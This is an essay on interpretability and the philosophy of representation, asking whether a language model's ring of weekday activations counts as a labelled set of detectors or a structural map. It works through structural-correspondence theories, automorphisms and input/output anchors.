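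In a test on nine directions, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, the couplings separated the three features cleanly. A simpler measure, how often one direction is active given another, also worked, but the cosines failed. Nine directions is a small test, but Bhalla and colleagues also applied the full method to an SAE without specifying which features to look for. It found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the method a workaround, because directions that respond to several things at once blur the couplings.

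Regrouping recovers a shape, but the couplings don't identify the domain it represents. Somebody had to read the texts associated with the new group to decide that it was about uncertainty, so the group was labelled in the same way as a single direction.

### An older dispute about axes

Philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that a network's states get their content from their positions in activation space, so that nearby states have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, thought this explained a good deal, such as why people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

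*All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) objects that a position is only a set of values on some axes, and that the axes need contents first. It discusses Churchland's example of a space of faces, where one axis might be the width of the nose. If that axis stood for the weight of the face's owner, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. The axis can't get its content from its relations to the concepts in the space, because those concepts are supposed to get their contents from the axes. It could get its content from a causal relation to noses, but Fodor and Lepore ask why causal relations couldn't then give DOG its content directly, without any space.

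This argument is a problem for both labels and maps. The idealised ring has no privileged axes to interpret first, so a labeller can't supply the contents that Fodor and Lepore demand. But if texts about Tuesday are enough to make the point at 51.4 degrees mean Tuesday, it is unclear what the ring contributes.

Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes don't matter. They proposed that two points in different networks represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own networks. To compare two networks, they measure the distance between every pair of points in each one and correlate the two lists. Seven days give 21 distances per network. Turning the axes by 20 degrees changes none of them, so the problem with the labels disappears. Reflecting or resizing the ring doesn't change the correlation either, and the two networks can have different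 numbers of units.

They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five categories. They encoded the samples in four ways, as if four species had different eyes, and trained five networks on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding gave correlations above 0.87. Across three of the encodings, the correlations were above 0.8, but two of those encodings were almost identical, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. The fourth encoding was a harder test because it had almost nothing in common with the others, and its correlations with them were somewhat lower.

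Fodor and Lepore answered that Churchland and his defenders had confused two kinds of space. The measured distances are between patterns of neural activity. Concluding from them that two networks *mean* the same thing requires an argument that neural similarity brings similarity of meaning, and Fodor and Lepore hadn't seen one. They also doubted that similarity was the right relation. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but it doesn't make "Nixon is dead" true. In the same way, Wednesday is next to Tuesday on the ring, but a network that answers "Wednesday" when the answer is Tuesday is still wrong.

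Later experiments support their first point. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures that each contained one pixel indicating the picture's class. The networks learned to rely on that pixel and ignore the rest of the picture. When the geometry of the pixels was favourable, these networks resembled macaque visual cortex as closely as normally trained networks did, judged by the distances between their activations. Without the pixel, the resemblance was low. Such methods are now widely used, although The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that the field still lacks an agreed account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

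Laakso and Cottrell's method also has to pair points in one network with points in the other, and it pairs those produced by the same stimulus. Their reply therefore shows that a geometry doesn't need meaningful axes, but comparing geometries still depends on the kind of causal link that labelling uses.

### What can be said for labels

Labels are still useful, partly because the tiles preserve the shape. Bhalla and colleagues accept that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, the amounts it assigns to its directions must preserve the geometry in some form. For example, a point at 60 degrees on the idealised ring is a little past Tuesday. With one direction per day, its code is about 0.87 of "Tuesday" and 0.19 of "Wednesday", and adding those two arrows gives back the exact point.

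But that reconstruction works because the two arrows are 51.4 degrees apart, and that angle is in the matrix D, not in the labels. Someone who had only the labels and assumed the directions were perpendicular would place every pair of days 1.41 apart. On the ring, the distances range from 0.87 to 1.95. If D is supplied along with the labels, Apollo Research objects that an enormous table of numbers isn't an explanation. In giving that reply, Apollo Research concedes that part of what the network encodes lies in how the directions are arranged.

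A defender can also label the sine and cosine axes as a pair, perhaps as "day of the week", and that label stays correct however far the axes turn. Informational semantics allows this, since a pair of values can covary with the day as well as a single value can. This seems to be the right response to the turned axes, but it gives up the idea that each direction has its own meaning. The label is also incomplete until it specifies that day d lies at the angle 2πd/7, and adding this makes the label a map.

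The simplest defence of labelling one direction at a time is that seven days need only seven labels. SAEs do learn directions selective for single days, and if Gupta and colleagues are right that the network has seven discrete weekday states, there may be nothing between the days to describe. Labels can also be informative for longer sequences. A direction for years that end in 4 and another for the 1980s together pick out 1984, and a researcher who only saw a smooth curve might miss both. Colour is harder to cover with a list of labels, because there is no natural number of hues at which to stop.

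Even for weekdays, the seven labels leave out the order of the days, and readers know that Wednesday follows Tuesday only because they already know the week. Whether this omission matters depends on how later layers use the ring. If they only detect whether the day is Tuesday, the labels describe everything they respond to. But if they find the day after Tuesday by moving one step around the ring, the labels leave out the fact that explains why the network gets the answer right.

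## Structural theories of representation: mapping and use

Calling the weekday ring a map of the week requires a definition of what makes one arrangement a map of another. The usual definition starts with a set of vehicles, a set of items in some domain, a relation on each side, and a function f that assigns an item to every vehicle. The two sides have a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles x and y,

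R(x, y) holds exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds.

On the idealised ring, let f map the point at angle 2πd/7 to day d. Let R(x, y) mean that point x is one step of 51.4 degrees anticlockwise from point y, and let S(a, b) mean that day a comes directly after day b. Tuesday's point is one step anticlockwise from Monday's, and Tuesday comes directly after Monday. Thursday's point is three steps from Monday's, and Thursday doesn't come directly after Monday. For all 49 ordered pairs of points, R holds between the points exactly when S holds between their days.

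If f matches vehicles and items one to one, as it does here, mathematicians call it an isomorphism. In a real network, texts about Tuesday produce many slightly different activations, so f has to be a looser mapping, such as a homomorphism, which allows several vehicles to share one item. R then has to allow for the scatter, and might mean that x is between 25.7 and 77.1 degrees anticlockwise from y. The correspondence stays exact as long as no activation is more than about 12.8 degrees from its day's angle. If some are further away, the resemblance is only approximate. One can measure how close it is by the share of pairs on which R and S agree, or by a score such as the stress that Tiblias and colleagues calculate.

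A mapping can also preserve one relation and lose another, as the curve of years in GPT-2 keeps their order but not their spacing.

### From shared structure to internal maps

The philosopher Chris Swoyer argued in 1991 that shared structure matters because it lets people draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. For example, if points on a ring represent the days of the week in order, someone can count two steps forward from Monday's point, reach Wednesday's, and conclude that Wednesday comes two days after Monday.

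In 1996 Robert Cummins described a case with no reasoner, a toy car that steers itself with a slotted card. A pin in the slot turns the front wheels right when the slot is right of centre and left when it is left of centre. As the car moves, cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card along, so the pin follows the slot. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a track, the car gets round without detecting the walls. Cummins also distinguished a representation's content from its target, which allows for mistakes. If a car is on one track with the card for another, there is nothing wrong with the card itself, but it doesn't fit its target.

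The card resembles the track because its bends correspond to the track's bends. The weekday ring can't resemble the week in this way, since the activation for Tuesday isn't a day. *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (O'Brien and Opie, 2004) defends a theory based on second-order resemblance, in which the vehicles need not share any properties with the items they represent, as long as the relations among the vehicles mirror the relations among the items. Under this theory, angles on the ring can correspond to days.

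William Ramsey used the idea in 2007 to argue that many of the states scientists call representations don't deserve the name. A detector, such as the state that makes a frog snap, responds to something and passes the effect on. Ramsey thought this made it only a link in a causal chain, while an internal map does something recognisably representational. Artiga (2026) defines "structuralism" as the view that structural representations are a distinctive and especially clear kind of representation because a system uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task. Some philosophers deny that structural representations differ from detectors. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* gives a single account of analog representation that covers both maps and liquid thermometers.

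### Why correspondence alone is nearly free

Artiga's definition includes the word "uses" because a correspondence alone is far too easy to obtain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces this worry back at least to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman replied to Bertrand Russell's view that our knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure. Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to little more than knowing how many things there are.

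The same reasoning applies to the week. Pick seven neurons at random from anywhere in a brain and call them n₀ to n₆. Let f assign Monday to n₀, Tuesday to n₁, and so on. In mathematics, a relation is just the set of ordered pairs for which it holds, so "comes directly after" is

S = {(Tue, Mon), (Wed, Tue), (Thu, Wed), (Fri, Thu), (Sat, Fri), (Sun, Sat), (Mon, Sun)}.

Now replace each day with its neuron:

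R = {(n₁, n₀), (n₂, n₁), (n₃, n₂), (n₄, n₃), (n₅, n₄), (n₆, n₅), (n₀, n₆)}.

We constructed R as a relation among the neurons such that R(x, y) holds exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds. The seven neurons are therefore isomorphic to the week. The construction used only the fact that there are seven neurons.

The neurons don't have to be connected, and seven pebbles would work just as well. The days can be assigned to the neurons in 5,040 ways, each of which is an isomorphism for a suitable R. Any seven items form 49 ordered pairs, so there are 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, possible two-place relations on them, and the same neurons correspond to every one in this way. If correspondence were enough for representation, any seven states would represent the week, the notes of the scale and the finishing order of every race with seven runners.

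This also undermines the contrast between the ring and a shuffled version of it. After the shuffle, neighboring points on the ring no longer correspond to consecutive days, but some other relation among the same seven points does match the order of the days. The shuffled ring is a bad map only if there is a reason to care about which points are neighbors and ignore that other relation.

One option is to admit only natural relations, such as distance, and exclude those that someone has to write out pair by pair. Shea thinks this would exclude too much, and that any exclusion needs a principle behind it. An example of his, which Williams repeats, suggests that it would also admit too much. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and the hues of seven of them happen to run round the colour wheel in the order of the days of the week. Similarity of hue is a natural relation, but no process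 in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as an input, so it isn't plausible that their hues represent anything. Paßler and Doerig (2024), who apply structural theories to conscious experience in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, note that painting the cells in rainbow colours would make no difference to later processing.

### Sensitivity and success

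Shea's answer, in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), and again in his 2018 book, is that a correspondence can help to fix content only if the system uses it. He puts a condition on each side of the mapping:

- Later processing must be systematically sensitive to R. If R holds between two vehicles, the processing must treat them in the same way whichever two they are, and if R comes in degrees, as angle does, the effects must vary with the degree.
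- S must matter to the system's task, and the correspondence between R and S must explain the system's success at it.

The first condition excludes the hues. It also excludes the relation we wrote out for seven random neurons, unless some later process responds to exactly those pairs.

To show why the second condition is needed as well, Williams imagines that distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain might be sensitive to those distances, but the match with the asteroids would do nothing to explain how the frog gets its food. (For a language model trained only on text, Williams finds it hard even to say what the task is.)

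On Shea's account, rats meet both conditions. When a rat is resting, its place cells can fire in sequences that follow routes through its surroundings. Before the rat sets off, they can also fire in the sequence of the route it is about to take. Shea supposes that the rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and picks the shortest. This finds short routes because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together.

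The explanation of success also has to be direct. Suppose the links between place cells matched differences in brightness more accurately than they matched distances. Shea still wouldn't say that the links represented brightness, because brightness could help explain the rat's route only through its connection with places.

When there are several candidate correspondences, Shea suggests asking which one would most improve the system's chances of success if it became more accurate. In one experiment, people learned to morph drawings of birds that differed in leg length and neck length, and the distances between patterns of activity in their brains matched the differences in both lengths together. A closer match to leg length alone would have helped them less, and a closer match to picture size would hardly have helped at all.

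This method can't determine whether the ring represents the days of the week or the seven notes of the scale. Both are cycles of seven, so any change that improves the ring's match to one also improves its match to the other. Only the requirement that the domain matter to the task can exclude the notes.

A set of signals can also have an order that no process uses. Shea's example is the honeybee's dance, in which more waggles mean that the nectar is farther away. The dances are ordered in the same way as the distances, but a bee that watches one dance flies off without comparing it with any other, so Shea doesn't count the dances as a structural representation. The weekday ring might likewise be only a well-organised set of seven signals, if later layers never relate one point to another.

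The ring would have a better claim if the network got from Monday's point to Wednesday's within a single calculation. The two points wouldn't have to be active at once, since the pin in Cummins's car occupies one position at a time. In Shea's terminology, the step between the points would have to *represent* "one day later", not merely correspond to it. The commentary *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* questions whether the step must represent the relation, because the psychologist Randy Gallistel's 1990 definition requires only that the representing system mirror it.

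Shea makes a different objection, that Gallistel's account would admit a system that simply stores a response to each state, because one can always define a relation among states from the responses they produce. For instance, two states might count as "consecutive" if the system responds to them with consecutive days. To exclude such cases, Shea requires that R exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. The angles between points on the ring meet this requirement because they are the same whatever later layers do with them.

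### Error by degrees

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make a stronger claim than Shea, that resemblance causes success. They rely on James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening to change X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the vehicle resembles its target, and Y is how well the system performs. They imagine an experiment that distorts the links between a rat's place cells after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat uses the resemblance, it should get worse at finding food as the distortion increases.

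Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's structure explains what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. The same change to the map could help in one maze and do harm in another, whereas a closer fit with the maze helps in both. This is their answer to the objection that, because the experimenters changed only the map, its structure is the cause and resemblance plays no part.

For example, two networks with the same idealised ring can differ in how they answer the 49 questions of the form "what day is k days after day d?", with k from 1 to 7. The first starts at the point for d, takes k steps round the ring and gives the day whose point is nearest. The second has stored all 49 answers. Suppose we rearrange the days on the ring and change each network so that it puts each day at its new point and still reads that point as the same day.

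| Order of the days round the ring | Correct by stepping | Correct from stored answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar order | 49 | 49 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday exchanged | 27 | 49 |
| Mon, Wed, Fri, Sun, Tue, Thu, Sat | 7 | 49 |

In the last row, stepping gives the right answer only when k is 7, because seven steps lead back to the starting day on any ring. Resemblance has a large effect on the first network but no effect on the second.

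The table also illustrates the reply about the maze. If a calendar reform put Wednesday before Tuesday, stepping round the second ring would give 49 correct answers, even though the network had not changed. The third ring would work perfectly with the existing calendar if the network took four steps for each day. Whether a ring resembles the week therefore depends on which relation the network uses.

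In this framework, a structural error occurs when a mechanism fails because one of its parts doesn't resemble its target closely enough. If the points for Tuesday and Wednesday are swapped on the ring, the ring has a structural error, even if every text about Tuesday reaches the point for Tuesday. A different kind of error occurs when a text mentions Wednesday and the activation lands on Tuesday's point. The ring may then be in the correct order, but the network has put the text in the wrong place on it, like a walker with an accurate map who is mistaken about where she is.

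But the ring with the exchanged days is a perfect map of a week in which Wednesday comes before Tuesday. If a structure represented whatever it resembled most closely, it could hardly ever be wrong. Something besides resemblance has to determine what the structure should resemble, which is why Cummins needed a separate target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the mechanism's function determines the target. If the network's function is to answer questions about the actual week, then the actual week is the target, and the exchanged ring is a poor map of it.

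Their expectation that performance will fall in proportion to the distortion seems too simple. In the stepping network, one can move Tuesday's point by up to 25 degrees and still get 49 correct answers, because the nearest point is always the right one. Moving it a little further suddenly produces mistakes. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow that resemblance helps only within a range, since a very detailed map takes many resources and may fit past experience too closely to be useful later. The stepping network has a different limit, because it can't use detail finer than about half a step.

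It is hard to say whether a point that is 20 degrees out of place is slightly wrong or entirely right. Shea holds that content should be only as precise as is needed to explain the system's success. If several slightly different mappings explain the success equally well, he accepts that the content is indeterminate between them.

### Positions and relations

Rearranging a trained network's representations of the days, along with everything that produces and uses them, would be very difficult. It is much easier to change an activation during a calculation and see what happens to the answer.

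In the simplest such experiment, the researcher asks the network what day is two days after Monday, replaces Monday's point with Friday's, and checks whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday. If it does, the network passes what we can call the position test, which shows that later layers respond to where the activation is. But a network that used the seven points only as labels, with a stored answer for each, would also pass, because the swap changes the label from "Monday" to "Friday".

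Paßler and Doerig describe how a system could be sensitive to positions and still discard the relations among them. Suppose similar colours produce overlapping patterns of activity in a brain area, but the next stage keeps only the strongest signal. Swapping the patterns for red and blue would change the output, but the output for orange would be as different from the output for red as from the output for blue.

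Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use a thermostat to make a similar point. Its metal strip bends by different amounts at different temperatures, and the shapes for 33 and 34 degrees are more alike than those for 33 and 17. One could alter the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17. The thermostat would still work as long as that shape occurred only at 33 degrees and put the furnace in the right state.

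The relation test instead moves every starting point by the same rotation. If θ is the angle of the starting point and φ is the rotation, a network that uses the angle should satisfy

answer(θ + φ) = answer(θ) + φ

for every starting point. With a rotation of 102.9 degrees, all seven answers should be two days later. This is the systematic sensitivity that Shea requires, in which the same relation has the same effect whichever points it holds between. The labels alone don't predict this result, because they contain no angles.

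However, the test is weaker than it looks when the rotation is a whole number of steps. Each day's point then lands exactly where another day's point was, so the test is equivalent to seven position tests at once, and a network that had stored the 49 correct answers would pass.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by testing cases where stored answers wouldn't help. Suppose the network saw only 35 of the 49 questions in training. It can't have stored answers to the other 14, but stepping round the ring would still give them. Alternatively, the experimenter can rotate the starting point by 20 degrees and measure the angle of the answer's activation, rather than check which word the network produces. If the network adds angles, the answer should turn by 20 degrees too. If it first sorts the starting point into one of seven days, the answer shouldn't move. A network could fail this second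 test and still use a relation, because it might count through seven separate positions and be insensitive to angles between them.

Williams discusses an experiment on language models that is close to a relation test but uses a straight shift instead of a rotation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models turn a country into its capital by adding a vector to the activation. Adding this vector made a model produce "Warsaw" where it would otherwise have produced "Poland". When the researchers added the vector from the Polish example to activations for other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". A list of countries and capitals gives no reason to expect one vector to work for so many pairs.

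The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it made the right city more likely without making it the model's answer. Williams calls it somewhat speculative that models work out the arrow from one pair of points and apply it to another. He also warns that sensitivity to one kind of arrow doesn't establish sensitivity to distances in general, so researchers have to test each proposed structure separately.

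Even a clean result on the relation test would meet only the first of Shea's two conditions. The stepping network with the days in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday would pass the test, because when its starting point turns by 20 degrees, so does its answer. But it gets 42 of the 49 questions wrong.

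## What symmetry leaves undecided, and what can settle it

The stepping network with its days in calendar order meets both of Shea's conditions. But we can still reassign every point on its ring to the following day, so that Monday's point stands for Tuesday. One step anticlockwise still leads to the next day, so the correspondence is as exact as before.

This odd interpretation also fits the network's answers. Asked what day comes two days after Monday, the network would represent Monday as Tuesday, add two days to get Thursday, and then output "Wednesday" for Thursday. The two errors cancel out for all 49 questions. If the interpretation is wrong, the reason must lie where words enter or leave the network, because the steps in between are consistent with it.

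### Counting the interpretations

Mathematicians call a rearrangement of the items in a domain an automorphism if it leaves the relations among them intact. Moving every day one place forward is an automorphism of the week. Wednesday comes directly after Tuesday, and after the move Thursday comes directly after Wednesday. If s is an automorphism and f is a structural correspondence, then

R(x, y) ⇔ S(f(x), f(y)) ⇔ S(s(f(x)), s(f(y))),

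where ⇔ means "exactly when". Applying f and then s therefore gives another correspondence, as accurate as the first. The converse also holds, since any two one-to-one correspondences between the same relations differ by an automorphism. An exploited correspondence therefore leaves as many candidate mappings as the exploited relations have automorphisms.

For seven days, the number of mappings depends on which relations the network uses. If it uses only which days are neighbours, Monday's point can stand for any of the seven days, and Tuesday's point can then stand for either neighbour of that day. These two choices fix the other five points, so there are 7 × 2 = 14 mappings, half of which run the week backwards. If the network uses the relation "the next day", this rules out the backward mappings and leaves 7.

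Only one mapping would remain if the days also had an addition with a fixed zero. The remainders after division by seven have one. Zero is the only remainder that changes nothing when we add it to another, so every automorphism has to leave it in place, and "next" then puts 1 after 0, 2 after 1, and so on. (Addition without "next" would allow six mappings, because multiplying every remainder by the same number from 1 to 6 preserves all the sums.)

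The days of the week have no such zero. It makes sense to add a number of days to a day, but not to add two days of the week together. Two days after Tuesday is Thursday, however we number the days. "Tuesday plus Wednesday" is 1 + 2 = 3, or Thursday, if Monday is 0, but it is 2 + 3 = 5, or Friday, if Sunday is 0. Zero belongs to the offsets, where it means "the same day". Moving every day forward by c preserves offsets, because

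(d + c) + k = (d + k) + c,

but it doesn't preserve sums, because

(a + c) + (b + c) = (a + b) + 2c.

To preserve sums, the second line would have to equal (a + b) + c, which happens only when c is 0. A network might convert days to numbers before adding them, but something would still have to determine which day is assigned 0, so seven rotations remain.

This count assumes that a step on the ring stands for "one day later". If a step could stand for any fixed number of days from 1 to 6, each of the six choices would allow seven rotations, or 42 mappings in all. In one of them, a step stands for two days, and the points in order stand for Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. We therefore need to fix what a step stands for as well as what the points stand for. A link between the step and words such as "tomorrow" would exclude the two-day mapping.

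Researchers who describe conscious experience mathematically have reached a similar result. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) assigns labels to felt qualities, such as the look of red, and argues that classes of label sequences related by automorphisms are empirically well defined, but individual sequences are not. On the ring, "Monday, then Wednesday" is in the same class as "Tuesday, then Thursday", and the seven pairs in this class have only the two-day gap in common. The abstract of a talk, World Wide's *Group Actions*, applies the idea to reference and argues that only the part of the space that no automorphism changes has a well-defined referent. A rotation moves every day of the week, so by this standard no single point on the ring refers to a day.

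### Uneven rings and inverted colours

All of this depends on the symmetry of the idealised ring. Activations scatter, and the curve of years in GPT-2 stretches towards the present, so a real weekday ring is unlikely to be perfectly even. An uneven structure may fit its domain in only one way, in which case nothing else would be needed to determine the correct rotation.

Philosophers have used this argument against the inverted spectrum, the idea that two people could behave alike even though tomatoes look to one as grass looks to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* arranges the colours in a solid with three axes: red to green, blue to yellow, and black to white. Turning the solid around its black-white axis would make the inversion detectable, because the strongest yellows are lighter than the colours that would replace them. The psychologist Stephen Palmer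 found three reversals that avoid this problem. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the last does both.

Other irregularities in how people see colour could also reveal these reversals. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so someone with red and green swapped would sort colours slightly differently. Dark yellow looks brown rather than yellow, but dark blue still looks blue. Citing the philosopher C. L. Hardin, the encyclopedia adds that red seems warm and blue cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations with temperature.

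Hilbert and Kalderon go further and claim that every possible space of felt qualities must lack symmetries. Sydney Shoemaker had pointed out that vision in black, white and grey seems easy to invert, and Ned Block had pointed out that other creatures might have a more symmetrical colour space than ours. *The scrambling theorem* (2006) rejects the appeal to irregularity altogether, offering a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colours is logically possible, whatever the symmetries of the space. That conclusion is about how colours feel, and it doesn't justify a scrambled interpretation of the ring, because a structural theory of content requires a mapping to preserve relations and most scramblings don't.

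Uneven spacing could remove most of the week's symmetry. Suppose the ring has gaps of 70 degrees between Friday and Saturday, 40 between Saturday and Sunday, 70 between Sunday and Monday, and 45 between each of the other pairs of neighbours. No rotation short of a full turn then maps the ring onto itself. One reflection still does, swapping Monday with Friday, Tuesday with Thursday, and Saturday with Sunday. If the direction of the steps matters too, the ring matches itself only when every day stays in place.

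But this doesn't help if the ring represents calendar time. Calendar days are equally long, so rotating the week leaves the time between every pair of days unchanged. The uneven ring is a slightly poor fit for the calendar, and shifting all seven days by one makes the fit no better or worse. Irregularity in the vehicle can make one mapping fit better than another only if the domain is irregular too. The domain would have to be something like how people spend their days, or how writers mention them, where the weekend stands apart.

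For the unevenness to help fix the content, the network would also have to use it. Suppose the stepping network from the previous examples still moves 51.4 degrees for each day and picks the nearest point. It answers all 49 questions correctly on the uneven ring, as it did on the even one. The wide gaps around the weekend contribute nothing to its success, so by Shea's second condition they don't help to fix the content. They might in a network that had to predict whether offices were open.

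Irregularity would also help someone who wanted to match two networks without knowing what any point stands for. Let D₁ and D₂ be the distances between points in the two networks. The task is to find the pairing π that minimises

Σ (D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(i), π(j)))².

For two copies of the idealised ring, 14 of the 5,040 possible pairings give a perfect score. For two copies of the uneven ring, only the correct pairing and its reflection do, and they tie because distances don't depend on direction. Noise would break the tie, but which pairing won would have nothing to do with the days.

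Abdou and colleagues, whose work Williams discusses, compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models with positions in CIELAB, a standard system of colour coordinates. The match was statistically significant but modest. The comparison started from known pairs, such as the word "violet" and the colour violet, so it supports the correct pairing but does not show that a search through all the pairings would have found it.

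A unique structural match could also pair states that have different causes. In a 1968 experiment described in the encyclopedia, Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people with normal colour vision to find the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. If we match two people by the structure of their colour experience, one person's pure green goes with the other's, even if different wavelengths produce them. If we match by wavelength, one person's pure green may go with the other's bluish green, and we can't determine from structure alone which pairing is right.

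### Ties to inputs and outputs

The obvious way to choose between the seven rotations is to look at what produces each point. The token "Monday" moves the network's activation to one particular point, and only one of the seven mappings makes that point represent Monday. We can call this link between a token and a point an anchor. A fly's internal compass also needs anchors, which visible landmarks provide.

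Paßler and Doerig describe a case where only the connections can settle the content. Activity in two brain areas has the same two-dimensional structure. In one area, the axes run from red to green and from blue to yellow. In the other, they run from unpleasant to pleasant feelings and from low to high arousal. If someone exchanged all the connections, each area could take over the other's function. The structure therefore can't settle the content, though an experimenter is tempted to infer the content from it because they know which stimuli produced the activity.

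In reply to Palmer, *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999) argues that symmetries permit undetectable inversions only if colour experience depends solely on what is inside the perceiver. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply, makes the similar claim that the nature of colour experience depends partly on relations to things outside the colour space.

Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment keeps the inner structure fixed and changes its ties to the world. On this planet the sky is yellow and grass is red, but people call the sky "blue" and the grass "green". A visitor from Earth wearing colour-inverting lenses notices no difference. At first, the visitor's belief that the sky is blue is false. Block argues that after enough time there, the belief comes to be about yellow, like the locals' belief, although the sky still looks the same to the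 visitor. If he is right, the content of the belief depends on its ties to the world and can change while the inner structure stays the same.

Suppose everyone started calling Tuesday "Monday", Wednesday "Tuesday", and so on. A trained network would still answer every question correctly without any change to its ring. The word "Monday" would still map to the same point on the ring, but people would mean a different day by it. An input token therefore links the ring to a word, and only the way people use that word can link the ring to a day.

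Input anchors also bring back the disjunction problem, because a stray text about Wednesday may send the activation to Tuesday's point. The structure helps here because each link between a word and a point supports one rotation. The words for the seven days normally support the mapping on which Monday's point means Monday, while the stray text supports one on which each point means the following day. Accepting the stray link as correct would make all seven normal links wrong, so it makes more sense to count the stray link as the mistake. A plain list of labels gives no comparable reason, because changing one label doesn't affect the others.

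Outputs can also serve as anchors. In the question about two days after Monday, the text doesn't name Wednesday, so no input token ties the answer's activation to that day. But the activation makes the network write "Wednesday". Requiring either the input links or the output links to be right rules out the cancelling mistakes at the start of this section, because the steps between them preserve the rotation.

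The two kinds of anchor can assign different contents to the same state. Suppose a network's only task is to name the day after the one in the text, and it does this by mapping each input point directly to the next day's name. The word "Monday" produces a state that makes the network write "Tuesday". That state could represent Monday or Tuesday, and both explanations account for every correct output. Paßler and Doerig repeat Shea's example of a firefly's flash, which signals a mate to other fireflies and prey to a predator. They take the content to depend on which later process uses the signal. The single-purpose network has only one later process, so this criterion doesn't settle which day the state represents. A second task would settle it. If the network also had to repeat the day in the text, using the same state, there would be a reason to take the state as representing Monday.

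### Whether anchors turn the map back into labels

If links to words settle what symmetry leaves undecided, the ring starts to look like a set of detectors. Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that structural representations and detectors are not distinct kinds. He is responding to Ramsey, who compared detectors to the infrared sensor in an automatic tap, which does the same job as a handle.

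Ramsey argues against counting detectors as representations, using the example of a tree planted for shade. The tree's owner exploits the way the shadow depends on the sun, but not to find out where the sun is. Ramsey concludes that exploiting a causal link is not enough for representation. Morgan replies that the length of the shadow also mirrors the height of the sun, so the owner exploits a structural correspondence too. If the shadow isn't a representation either, structural theories need a further condition on how the system uses the correspondence, and defenders of detectors can add the same condition. For Dretske, a detector becomes a representation when a system uses it to control behaviour whose success depends on the thing detected.

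Morgan then points out that many detectors have internal structure. The activity of certain neurons in fruit flies varies in proportion to temperature, so relations among their states mirror relations among temperatures. The simplest case is a detector with only two states, on and off. Defenders of maps also can't easily reject causal links, because Gallistel's definition, which Morgan considers the best available account of structural representation, already requires causal relations to sustain the correspondence. On that account, anchors are part of what makes something a map.

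A kitchen scale shows how gradual the change is. If its pointer moves with every gram, the order of its positions matches the order of the weights. We can make the scale coarser, so that the pointer moves only every ten grams, then every hundred, until it has just two positions, one for weights below a kilogram and one for the rest. The positions still correspond to the order of the weights at every stage, but the last scale is just a detector of things that weigh a kilogram or more.

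Timing also seems to give a plain list of labels a structure on which its success depends, since its detectors must switch on in the right order, but this order carries no information about how the labelled items are related. If a text mentions Monday, then Thursday, then Monday again, working detectors switch on in that order only because each one is right on each occasion. The ring puts Thursday three steps after Monday, even if no text ever mentions the two days together.

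Defenders of maps can also reply that rearranging the points harms the stepping network but not the one with stored answers. Both networks have the same anchors, so anchors don't capture this difference. Morgan's scale of cases is compatible with this, but the two networks fall far apart on it.

A more ambitious reply is that a map needs only one anchor. Once Monday's point stands for Monday, the steps between points determine what the other six stand for, whereas a list needs a separate anchor for each label. In Shea's example, vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and knowing what the eagle call means doesn't help us interpret the snake call. We can test the reply by counting how many mappings remain as we add anchors.

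| What the network's use of the points settles | No anchor | Monday | Monday and Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a list of seven labels) | 5,040 | 720 | 120 |
| Which days are neighbours | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| A step stands for some fixed number of days | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| A step stands for "the next day" | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The map needs two anchors, except in the last row, where one is enough because the meaning of the step is already settled. The list needs six anchors if each point stands for a different day, because the seventh label follows by elimination.

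So the reply is roughly right about the week, but it doesn't establish a difference in kind. With two states, a list and a map both need one anchor, which fits Morgan's claim that an on-off detector is the smallest map. The difference grows with the number of items. A list of the 188 objects in the sky sphere experiments would need 187 anchors, while three suitable anchors would fix the position of every object on an accurate globe.

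The reply also describes what a structure could do, which may not be what it does in a language model. A language model constantly reads and writes the names of all seven days. Each point has its own links to a word, and those links would be enough to tell the days apart even if the points were in no order. The structure still helps to sort correct links from mistakes, but it isn't needed to supply a missing label.

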